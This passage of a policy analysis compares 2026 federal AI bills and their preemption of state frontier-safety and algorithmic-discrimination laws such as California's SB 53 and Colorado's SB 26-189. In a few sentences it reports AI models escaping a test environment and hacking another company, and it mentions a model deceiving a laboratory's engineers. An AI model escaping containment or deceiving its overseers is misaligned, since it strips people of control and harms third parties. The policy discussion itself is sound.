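Most of these comparisons come from *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum. The federal draft is stricter than the state laws on audits and could be much stricter on long violations, since a developer that went 30 days without a framework could owe up to $30 million. It is weaker on incident reporting, since a model's deception of a laboratory's engineers would not by itself require a report. The draft also exempts frontier developers with revenue of $50 million or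 less, while the state laws impose some duties on frontier developers of any size.

CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, would license the auditors and receive incident reports. Its authorized budget would rise to $100 million a year, from the $15 million it gets now, according to Trahan's office. The auditors would check whether each large developer complied with the law and whether its safeguards were adequate. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Representative Jay Obernolte's office says that people could not sue an auditor over losses from a model it had audited.

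Like the preemption, the duties to publish frameworks, report incidents and undergo audits would expire after three years, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Preemption normally doesn't repeal a state statute, so California could probably enforce SB 53 again if Congress let both lapse.

### Five state laws under the three texts

The table applies each proposal to five laws, treating Colorado's original act as if it were still in force. It quotes the words that determine each result.

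| State or city law | White House recommendations | Blackburn draft | Great American AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Displaced: "regulate AI development" | Unclear: the early plan covered catastrophic risk laws, and the savings clause protects only "generally applicable law" | Displaced: "specifically regulating the development" of a model |
| New York RAISE Act | Displaced: "regulate AI development" | Unclear, for the same reasons | Displaced: "specifically regulating the development" of a model |
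| Colorado SB 24-205 (original) | Deployers' duties unclear: "unduly burden"; developers' duties displaced: "regulate AI development" | Probably spared, unless it "conflicts with" a federal provision | Deployers' duties spared: "use of any artificial intelligence system"; developers' duties unclear: "specifically regulating" |
| Colorado SB 26-189 (replacement) | Notices unclear: "unduly burden"; developers' documentation probably displaced: "regulate AI development" | Probably spared, unless it "conflicts with" a federal provision | Deployers' duties spared: "use of any artificial intelligence system"; developers' documentation unclear: "specifically regulating" |
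| New York City Local Law 144 | Unclear: "unduly burden" | Probably spared, unless it "conflicts with" a federal provision | Spared for tools bought from a vendor: "use of any artificial intelligence system" |

Parts of the frontier laws might survive the House draft. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk in terms of a company's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, according to the text on CounselStack. California could therefore argue that a duty to report incidents involving models already on the market concerns events after deployment. The sponsors clearly meant to replace the state reporting rules, but a court would start with the bill's text.

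Local Law 144 is the simplest case under the House draft. It requires a bias audit before an employer uses a hiring tool, but by then the vendor has normally deployed the model by putting it on sale. It is harder to say when deployment begins if an employer trained its own tool and never offered it to anyone else.

### The dispute over Colorado's replacement law

Lawyers and commentators agree that the House draft would displace SB 53 and the RAISE Act, but they disagree about Colorado's SB 26-189. Bullock wrote that the draft would "almost certainly preempt" it. *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, a reply in the newsletter Out of Control, called that conclusion "almost certainly wrong".

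Bullock's argument depends on the phrase "specifically regulating", which appears in no existing preemption statute. He considers it narrower than "relating to", the broad wording of the federal pensions law, but broader than a clause covering only laws that expressly regulate a subject. Courts often look at what a state law does in practice, so that legislatures can't avoid preemption through careful wording. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), for example, the Supreme Court held that federal law preempted a California ban on selling certain pork because the ban in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operated. Bullock expects courts to treat AI laws the same way, so that a state rule would be preempted if a company could realistically comply only by changing how it trains a model, even if the rule was written as a regulation of use.

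*Out of Control* replies that Bullock repeatedly leaves out the word "model". The draft defines a model as the numerical weights that training produces, and it treats the products built around a model separately. Colorado's law uses "developer" for anyone who builds a decision tool, including many companies that never train a model. MultiState's *How States Are Approaching AI Developer Definitions in AI Legislation* explains that state definitions of "developer" vary and determine whether a company's duties begin when it builds a system or when someone uses it.

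Two hypothetical vendors of hiring tools illustrate where the disagreement matters. The first adds instructions, filters and a website to another company's model. It has developed a product but not a model, so Colorado could regulate it. The second trains its own small scoring model on past hiring records. The preemption clause covers "any" model, regardless of size, so this vendor counts as a model developer. Colorado requires it to document its training data and the model's limitations. The vendor could argue that this requirement regulates development, while Colorado could reply that it applies to the sale of a finished product.

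The draft's text supports Out of Control on most of SB 26-189. The requirements for notices, corrections and human review concern the use of a system, and the draft expressly protects them. Bullock's warning applies more strongly to vendors that train their own models. It would have applied even more strongly under SB 24-205, whose duty of care could have led such a vendor to retrain its model, though the vendor might have met part of that duty by giving customers better instructions.

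### Why the line reversed the order's emphasis

The December order criticized Colorado's law for its supposed effect on AI outputs, which the White House linked to "woke" AI. Under the House draft, preemption depends instead on when a rule applies and whom it binds. Most duties in SB 53 fall on the company that trains a model, and many apply before release. Colorado's heaviest duties fell on employers, lenders and other deployers, usually long after someone else had trained the model. A test based on timing therefore protects most of Colorado's approach, regardless of its politics.

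The reversal is clearest in the House draft. The White House recommendations would also limit state rules on the use of AI, which is consistent with the administration's complaints about Colorado. They therefore threaten both frontier safety laws and algorithmic discrimination laws, though the threat to frontier laws is more direct. Trahan's office, by contrast, lists civil rights and workplace protections among the general laws that the House draft would preserve.

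The House draft also treats the two kinds of law differently in what it would add to federal law. It would override California's SB 53 but make much of its content federal law. It would leave Colorado most of its power over automated decisions, but would add no comparable federal protection for job or loan applicants in states without such a law.

### The case for federal control of development

Supporters of the line between building and using AI argue that a model is a national product from the start. Obernolte and Trahan wrote that the most advanced systems are "built in one state and used in all 50". American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* adds that consumer harms from AI products have traditionally been a matter for the states.

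This argument is stronger against future state laws than against SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which are nearly identical. A serious problem would arise if two states set incompatible rules on training or testing.

National security gives a better reason for federal control. Only the federal government has intelligence agencies and classified information about threats, and it already intervenes when frontier models alarm officials. On June 12, 2026, the administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, and Anthropic withdrew it from all users to comply. Bullock cites this as evidence that Congress needs to create a proper legal process. But federal safety duties would not require preemption, since Congress could set them as a minimum and let states require more.

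Bullock opposes the draft as written but considers its safety provisions the best proposed in Congress. He argues that developers can satisfy state law with frameworks that contain very little, and cites xAI's brief, general framework under SB 53 as an example. The Commerce Department could require more detail and set conflict-of-interest rules for auditors. Under Illinois's law, the developer chooses and pays its auditor, and Bullock fears that auditors will compete to be the least demanding.

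### Objections to the line

Building and using AI overlap in practice. American Action Forum notes that developers keep fine-tuning and updating frontier models after release. A state rule about a chatbot's behavior might regulate use of the current version, but a developer might have to retrain the next version to comply, which would count as development under the draft.

Duties on the developers of high-risk systems also cross the line between building and using AI. *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026), a brief from Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that algorithmic discrimination "cannot be patched at the application layer" because only developers control the training data. This goes too far, because an employer can change a cutoff score, give the score less weight or stop using the tool, and any of these may reduce a disparity.

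ARI's argument about evidence is more persuasive. A rejected applicant may need the developer's testing records to show why a system favored one group, but she could ask a court to order their release only once she had some reason to sue.

Federal rules might also be weaker than they look. Bullock found that the draft lets auditors judge a developer's safeguards inadequate without clearly requiring the developer to fix them. The draft protects employees who report violations of federal law, but not those who report a serious danger that breaks no law, whom SB 53 protects in some cases. Enforcement would depend heavily on Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who has generally been skeptical of AI safety concerns. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) quotes J.B. Branch of Public Citizen as saying the duties would be "just words on paper" without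 enough federal staff.

Bullock's main objection is that the draft would block new state laws on model development between 2027 and 2029, even if Congress had not acted on the same risk. SB 53 and its successors were meant as first steps, and he expects more dangerous models to create support for tougher laws in those years. The three-year limit reduces the problem, but Congress could renew the ban without updating the 2026 safety rules.

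He would accept a narrower exchange in which federal rules on transparency, incidents and audits replaced only the state laws on those subjects. He predicted that most AI safety advocates would then support the bill or stay neutral. He wrote that if the sponsors already believed their clause was this narrow, they could amend it to make that clear.

### How the House draft was received

Democrats opposed the draft within hours. The House Democratic Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy said it "does not meet the enormity of the moment", McGuireWoods reported. The commission also said the draft could not serve as a basis for productive dialogue, according to Andy Jung's commentary for the Washington Legal Foundation. House Democrats had already introduced the GUARDRAILS Act in March to protect states' power to regulate AI, as Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework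 to preempt states* reported.

Two union presidents, Randi Weingarten of the American Federation of Teachers and Sara Nelson of the Association of Flight Attendants, answered with a "hard no" and called the draft a giveaway to the AI industry at workers' expense. The draft would leave many workplace rules on AI in place and would require employers to disclose when AI was a substantial factor in a mass layoff. But it could still preempt a state rule that made vendors change how they train hiring models.

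Safety groups liked parts of the bargain but opposed preempting state laws in exchange. ARI's president, Brad Carson, called preemption a "generational mistake", and the group ran advertisements in Trahan's home state even before the draft came out. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and supported independent audits, but said the draft did not justify limiting the states. Both groups also wanted states to remain free to protect children, which the draft did little to address.

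Anthropic took a more limited position, arguing that preemption should be "construed narrowly, with ambiguity resolved in favor of preserving state authority". Jung saw this as a sign that companies were becoming less supportive of preemption. The statement is better read as a condition on preemption, since Anthropic asked for a narrow reading of the clause rather than its removal. Anthropic's rule would help Colorado in the dispute over vendors' duties but do little to protect SB 53, which the draft covers even when read narrowly.

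Insurance Journal reported that other technology companies welcomed the limits on states, but the industry was divided over the federal duties. NetChoice, a trade group, warned that the audits could expose trade secrets. The White House had been skeptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called preemption itself a "non-starter". The sponsors had not formally introduced the draft by July, and ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* reported that many observers did not expect that version to get through committee or pass the House.

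## Whether a narrower federal deal could leave frontier safety laws standing

Congress could make at least three kinds of deal over state AI laws. It could override state rules on how businesses use AI, including algorithmic discrimination laws, and leave frontier safety laws standing. None of the main federal bills does this, although it would match the White House's complaints about "woke" AI. Congress could instead replace state frontier laws with federal rules and keep state rules on AI use, as Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed in the summer of 2026. Or it could set a federal floor and let states go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that, as of early December, none of the three leading frontier bills would override a stronger state law.

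### Overriding discrimination laws and sparing frontier laws

Some supporters of preemption consider algorithmic discrimination laws a worse problem than frontier safety laws. Dean Ball, the former administration adviser, argued in early 2025 that bills like Colorado's would bring EU-style AI regulation to the United States. He objected that they made ordinary businesses assess and document their software before it had harmed anyone, even though discrimination was already illegal. Ball had opposed California's SB 1047 but was much less critical of SB 53.

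Ball's draft statute nevertheless targets state rules on model development and leaves uses of AI to the states. These views are compatible, because a law's merits don't determine which government should write it. Someone can think that Colorado had the right to pass its law but was wrong to do so, and that California's law is sensible but covers a subject Congress should regulate. So the strongest critics of discrimination laws do not always favor a deal that overrides only those laws.

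Businesses that use AI would gain the most from a narrower deal. The US Chamber of Commerce, which represents many of them, has complained mainly about rules on automated decisions. But it asked for a single federal framework and has not offered to leave frontier laws alone in exchange for relief from those rules.

A narrower deal would also benefit business less than it would have a year ago, because Colorado has dropped its duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which was companies' main complaint. The deal would now override Colorado's notice and human review requirements, Illinois HB 3773, New York City's bias audits and California's rules on automated decisions.

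A narrower deal would be difficult to draft. Congress could adopt a parity rule, barring states from penalizing a business for using AI to make a decision that would be lawful if a person made it. Suppose an Illinois warehouse uses a model that favors applicants who live nearby, and so rejects more Black applicants than white ones. Under the parity rule, a rejected applicant could sue only if Illinois's general civil rights law prohibited a human manager from applying the same preference. She would also lose her right under HB 3773 to know that the employer used AI, unless the rule preserved notice requirements.

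Congress would have to settle three other points:

- The main federal statutes on employment and credit discrimination expressly preserve most state law, so the new act would need to explain how it fits with them.
- A vendor that trains its own hiring model has duties under Colorado's replacement law. The clause would have to cover those duties without also covering a frontier developer's duty to document its model.
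- Under *Murphy v. NCAA*, Congress would need to give businesses a federal right to use AI free of the listed state rules.

Leaving the frontier laws in place would be the easiest part. The bill could exempt state rules on catastrophic risk, using the definition that California and New York already share.

Nobody has formally proposed this exact deal, so civil rights groups have had little occasion to respond to it, but their objection to broader preemption also applies here. People are already losing jobs and loans because of biased systems, and Congress would remove their protections while keeping rules against a catastrophe that has not happened. Those people would get nothing in exchange, since SB 53 does not help rejected applicants.

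General civil rights law would still apply, but an applicant who never learns that a model scored her is unlikely to sue. Federal enforcement has also weakened since April 2025, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against disparate impact. That left more of the work to states and private lawsuits.

The contrast between present and future harm has been less sharp since the summer of 2026, when OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked another company. A frontier law that requires a report on such an incident also addresses something that has already happened. This strengthens the case for keeping frontier laws, but it does not weaken the case for keeping algorithmic discrimination laws.

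Democrats would almost certainly block the deal. It would need some of their votes to reach 60 in the Senate, and it would require them to give up the laws their civil rights allies care about most. AI safety groups might be tempted by it, but many have committed to a broader position. In a September 16 letter to the Senate, published by ARI (2026), groups including the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode, Consumer Reports and Public Citizen asked for a federal floor and urged Congress not to "eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards". The letter is about catastrophic risk and does not mention discrimination, so it doesn't show how hard the safety groups would fight for laws like Colorado's.

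### Whether frontier laws deserve separate treatment

The argument for sparing frontier laws is that a patchwork of three similar laws, which the regulated companies can tolerate, is a weak reason for federal intervention. Only three states have enacted such laws, and all three built them on the same elements, according to the American Enterprise Institute. The main duties fall on a handful of companies with large legal departments. OpenAI has endorsed the approach of all three states, and Anthropic supported SB 53 before it passed.

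The similarity of the laws also helps supporters of preemption. If three statutes require nearly the same documents, Congress can copy those requirements into federal law and the public will lose little of what it has now. The main loss would be the states' power to require more later, so much of the dispute over preempting frontier laws is about laws that states have not yet passed.

California lawmakers proposed such laws on December 7, in a package that would impose a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, set safety standards, strengthen human oversight and require emergency shutdown plans, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). Attorney General Rob Bonta and a state senator presented what appears to be the same effort as a way to impose "speed limits" on AI, according to CBS News's *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen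 AI guardrails*. While SB 53 lets developers choose their own safeguards, a moratorium would bar developers from building certain systems. A laboratory in San Francisco could not follow that rule only for its Californian customers.

Opponents of state frontier laws can fairly cite this package because it weakens the claim that these laws are all modest and alike. That claim was much easier to defend when New York rewrote the RAISE Act to match SB 53. But the package is only a proposal, and frontier bills can fail or shrink under pressure, as bills in Utah, Nebraska and Tennessee did. California's governor also vetoed SB 1047 in 2024.

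Obernolte and Trahan argued for national rules in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. They accepted that many state efforts "reflect serious work" but said that "risks created by AI don't stop at state lines". This is a good argument for federal rules but a weaker one against state rules, since a danger that crosses state lines also threatens people in California, whose legislature may want to act if Congress doesn't.

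*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi 2026), finds that California's decisions about how to implement SB 53 will affect AI governance across the country and abroad. Supporters of SB 53 can count that as a benefit, because residents of states without such a law can read the same safety frameworks. Opponents can object that residents of other states did not elect California's legislature.

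National security is the best reason to treat frontier laws as a federal matter, but the present laws hardly interfere with it, since SB 53 allows redactions and does not apply where it conflicts with a federal contract. A state order to stop training a model that the Defense Department wanted would be a much more serious interference. Congress could prevent this by exempting models built for the federal government, while leaving the disclosure laws in place.

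### Replacing frontier laws and sparing the rest

Obernolte and Trahan's June draft, the Great American AI Act, would have blocked state laws on model development for three years. They narrowed that preemption clause after seven weeks of comments, according to Capitol Releases. In July they introduced the revised bill as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Four more members joined them, two from each party, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

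Section 9 of the bill, in the text of the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), no longer refers to model development in general. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas, all tied to catastrophic risk:

- disclosure of how a developer assesses and manages the risk, including its test results;
- audits and other checks by outsiders, including any certification or approval a developer needs before training or releasing a model;
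- reports to government of safety incidents.

Under the bill, states would keep their generally applicable laws, rules on businesses that use AI, protections for children and control over government purchasing. The bill names civil rights law as a way for states to regulate deployers.

The July text largely settles the argument over Colorado's replacement law in the law's favor, because a hiring tool's documentation is unrelated to catastrophic risk. However, the text lets states regulate deployers "provided that no substantive obligations are imposed on developers" over training or release, and a vendor might still argue that this phrase implies a wider ban. The better reading is that the phrase limits an exception without creating a separate ban.

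SB 53 and the RAISE Act would lose most of their force under the clause, which the sponsors' summary says is aimed at those two laws and Illinois's SB 315. But the meaning of "new" is open to dispute. California could argue that SB 53's duties are old because they were in force before Congress acted. A developer could reply that "new" means any duty beyond the federal ones, and that states may not "adopt or enforce" a law that imposes one. Even a sympathetic account in Policy Gradients, a Foundation for American Innovation publication, describes the bill as taking precedence over "new state laws". If Congress means to displace the existing statutes, it should name them or delete "new".

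SB 53's ban on retaliation against employees who report serious dangers might survive on any reading, because it does not concern disclosure by the developer, audits or incident reports. That could matter, because ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticizes the federal bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations.

The clause may also leave states free to pass much harsher laws than those it removes. A state moratorium on self-improving AI requires no disclosure, audit or report, so section 9 does not clearly cover it. A developer would have to argue that the ban obstructs the bill's system, which lets the commerce secretary suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Congress could preempt California's transparency law but leave the state free to ban a kind of research, which the sponsors probably did not intend.

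The July text is also less generous to the states than its narrow subject suggests. Its ban on state rules would be permanent, whereas the June draft's would have expired after three years. The ban would take effect as soon as the bill became law, but developers would have up to a year to publish their federal safety frameworks. During that time, developers might not be required to have one under either state or federal law, unless California won its argument about the word "new".

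The federal duties would also not apply to some companies that state law covers. Under California's SB 53, a developer that had $700 million in revenue last year and has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations is a large frontier developer and must publish a safety framework. If it had spent $800 million on AI development over three years, it would fall below H.R. 9925's $1 billion threshold for that duty, and the state could no longer impose it. The federal test would cover other companies that SB 53's main duties do not, such as a laboratory with $60 million in revenue and $2 billion in AI spending. Commerce could raise the federal thresholds by regulation but not lower them.

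Narrowing the clause won new support. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that works on technology policy, endorsed the bill, and the Alliance for a Better Future called it "a serious step forward", according to Capitol Releases. Charlie Bullock of LawAI had predicted that most AI safety advocates would accept a clause about this narrow. He was only partly right, since ARI called the bill an improvement but still objected to preemption. Public Knowledge was later among the groups that asked for a federal floor in a September letter.

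The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee, and it was still pending in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*. Eleven other AI or related bills had moved faster over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Senate negotiators were meanwhile working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). The coalition's letter reached the Senate two days after that report.

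### Anthropic's October bill

On October 16, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, the draft mostly followed the FRONTIER Act on state law. The draft would have overridden SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 but preserved other laws, including those on child safety.

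Anthropic's draft went further in that it was written to stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on grounds of catastrophic risk. Nathan Calvin of Encode, the AI safety campaign group, argued that this "likely makes it harder than under existing law" to get a court order against a dangerous model. For example, if a model had helped someone attack a hospital network, the state's attorney general might ask a judge to order the model offline to prevent another attack. The July FRONTIER Act would not clearly prevent such an order, but Anthropic's clause might have, even though the order would rest on ordinary state law.

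The federal oversight that states would have received in return was also weaker. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court, which would not have deferred to the department. Evaluators could have certified themselves, and the department could not have set standards for them or for what counts as a safe model. With state law preempted, only a new act of Congress could have made the rules stricter. Nat Purser of AVERI, an organization that works on AI auditing, said that a law preempting many state safety laws should at least create a federal system "that can evolve in time".

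The draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act in some ways but not all. Hashim praised its rules on company security, automated AI research and models that escape containment. A company could also have a principled reason to want judges involved, since the government had used export controls against one of Anthropic's models in June. But Congress can give companies due process against a hasty federal order without disabling state courts.

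After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that the preemption language was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. To match Anthropic's earlier call for narrow preemption, the revision would have to preserve state court orders and lawsuits under general law, and list the duties it replaced. It would still override SB 53 unless Anthropic also changed the clause's purpose. Transformer's December comparison of the leading bills did not include Anthropic's.

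### A federal floor

The next proposals would no longer override stronger state laws. On November 19, Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, and a discussion draft followed in early December. Jacobs called the act "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Maloy said it "leaves room for Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own". Nine months earlier, the White House had helped stop a frontier safety bill in Utah.

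Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act at about the same time. Trahan also revised the FRONTIER Act so that it no longer preempts stronger state laws. Obernolte, who led the July version with her, has not formally joined the new one, although Hashim and colleagues report that the two are still talking. His absence fits the idea that Republicans were getting preemption from the bargain, but it doesn't necessarily mean he has rejected the revision.

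| Proposal | State frontier safety laws | State rules on the use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (June draft) | Overridden for three years | Mostly spared |
| FRONTIER Act (July, H.R. 9925) | Overridden on disclosure, audits and incident reports, with no end date | Spared |
| Anthropic's draft (October) | Overridden, with a bar on state suspensions of models | Child safety and some other laws spared |
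| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Stronger laws spared | Stronger laws spared |
| MONITOR Act | Stronger laws spared | Stronger laws spared |
| SAFE AI Act (December draft) | Stronger laws spared | Stronger laws spared |

A federal floor would leave both kinds of state law standing, so Congress would not have to decide which victims matter more. It would also place the heaviest burden on developers, who would take on new federal duties while keeping their existing state ones. In its June proposal, OpenAI accepted strict federal rules on the understanding that Congress would preempt state laws on the same risks. A floor would not preempt those laws, so developers that supported a federal law in principle could oppose this version.

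Congress could preserve any state law that gives greater protection than the federal act, but it is not always clear which law is stronger. Suppose a federal law required incident reports within 24 hours but covered only incidents that had caused harm, while New York allowed 72 hours and included near misses. Each would be stricter in one way. It would be safer to preserve every state law that a developer can obey along with the federal one. The developer would then report harmful incidents within 24 hours and near misses within 72. Both SB 53 and the RAISE Act already let the state accept equivalent federal reports, which would save some duplicate filing.

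Federal approval of models creates a harder problem. The MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. If the Commerce Department approved a model and California banned it, the developer could cite *Geier*, the airbag case, to argue that Congress had left the decision to federal experts. A bill meant to set only a floor should therefore state that approval meets the federal minimum but gives no right to release the model in violation of state law. The SAFE AI Act would raise the same issue because it would let federal officials limit how fast a company's models improve, and a state might choose a lower limit.

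Companies would also have to follow the strictest state. This is already true of much product regulation, but Congress might want a limited exception where two states' rules together make it impossible to train a model lawfully. No such conflict exists among the three current laws.

### Bargaining after the midterms

According to Hashim and colleagues, Democrats won the midterm elections in November 2026 and will take control of Congress in January. They will then decide which bills reach a vote, so Republican leaders will no longer be able to put a moratorium in a budget bill, as they did in 2025. A bill that overrides state law will have to include something Democrats want.

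The move away from preemption began before the election. The coalition asked for a floor in September, and Anthropic promised to rewrite its clause in October, after a summer of public warnings from employees and incidents in which AI models escaped control. Even before the vote, few Democrats were willing to trade state laws for weak federal rules. The election result improved their position and gave them less reason to settle quickly.

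It did not let them enact a floor by themselves. A bill still needs 60 votes in the Senate and Trump's signature, or two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer. Other Republicans may be open to persuasion. Conservatives such as Chip Roy opposed preemption in June, and Representative Nathaniel Moran has urged fellow Republicans to answer voters' worries about AI with safeguards that still let the country move fast. But it is easier for a conservative to oppose a federal ban on state laws than to vote for a new federal regulator.

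The White House has moved closer to strict oversight of frontier models without endorsing state laws on them. Transformer's December briefing describes the administration's approach as approval before release in all but name, and a White House body called the SI Force has set a December 31 deadline for frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors. That is more than California or New York requires, but it leaves California's SB 53 in force. Because the administration wants outside audits, it can no longer easily object that a published safety framework is too burdensome, though it can still object to states writing the rules. It did so in its March recommendations to Congress, which it is not known to have withdrawn.

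Senator Ted Cruz's position is less certain. His clearest statements on state AI laws date from 2025. He will lose the chair of the Commerce Committee when Democrats take over the Senate, and Maria Cantwell, his main opponent on the moratorium, is in line to replace him. *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026) sets out her principles for dealing with catastrophic risks and other harms. Cruz could still help Republicans block a federal floor, since 41 senators can hold up most bills.

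Each party can therefore stop the other's preferred deal, and a stalemate would leave the state laws as they are. That outcome favors supporters of frontier safety laws more than it did a year ago, because SB 53 is in force, the RAISE Act and Illinois's law start in 2027, and California is considering stricter rules. The prospect of a stalemate also gives developers that want a single national standard a reason to offer more in exchange for one. Any bill that Congress has not passed by January 3, 2027, will lapse and have to be reintroduced in the new Congress.
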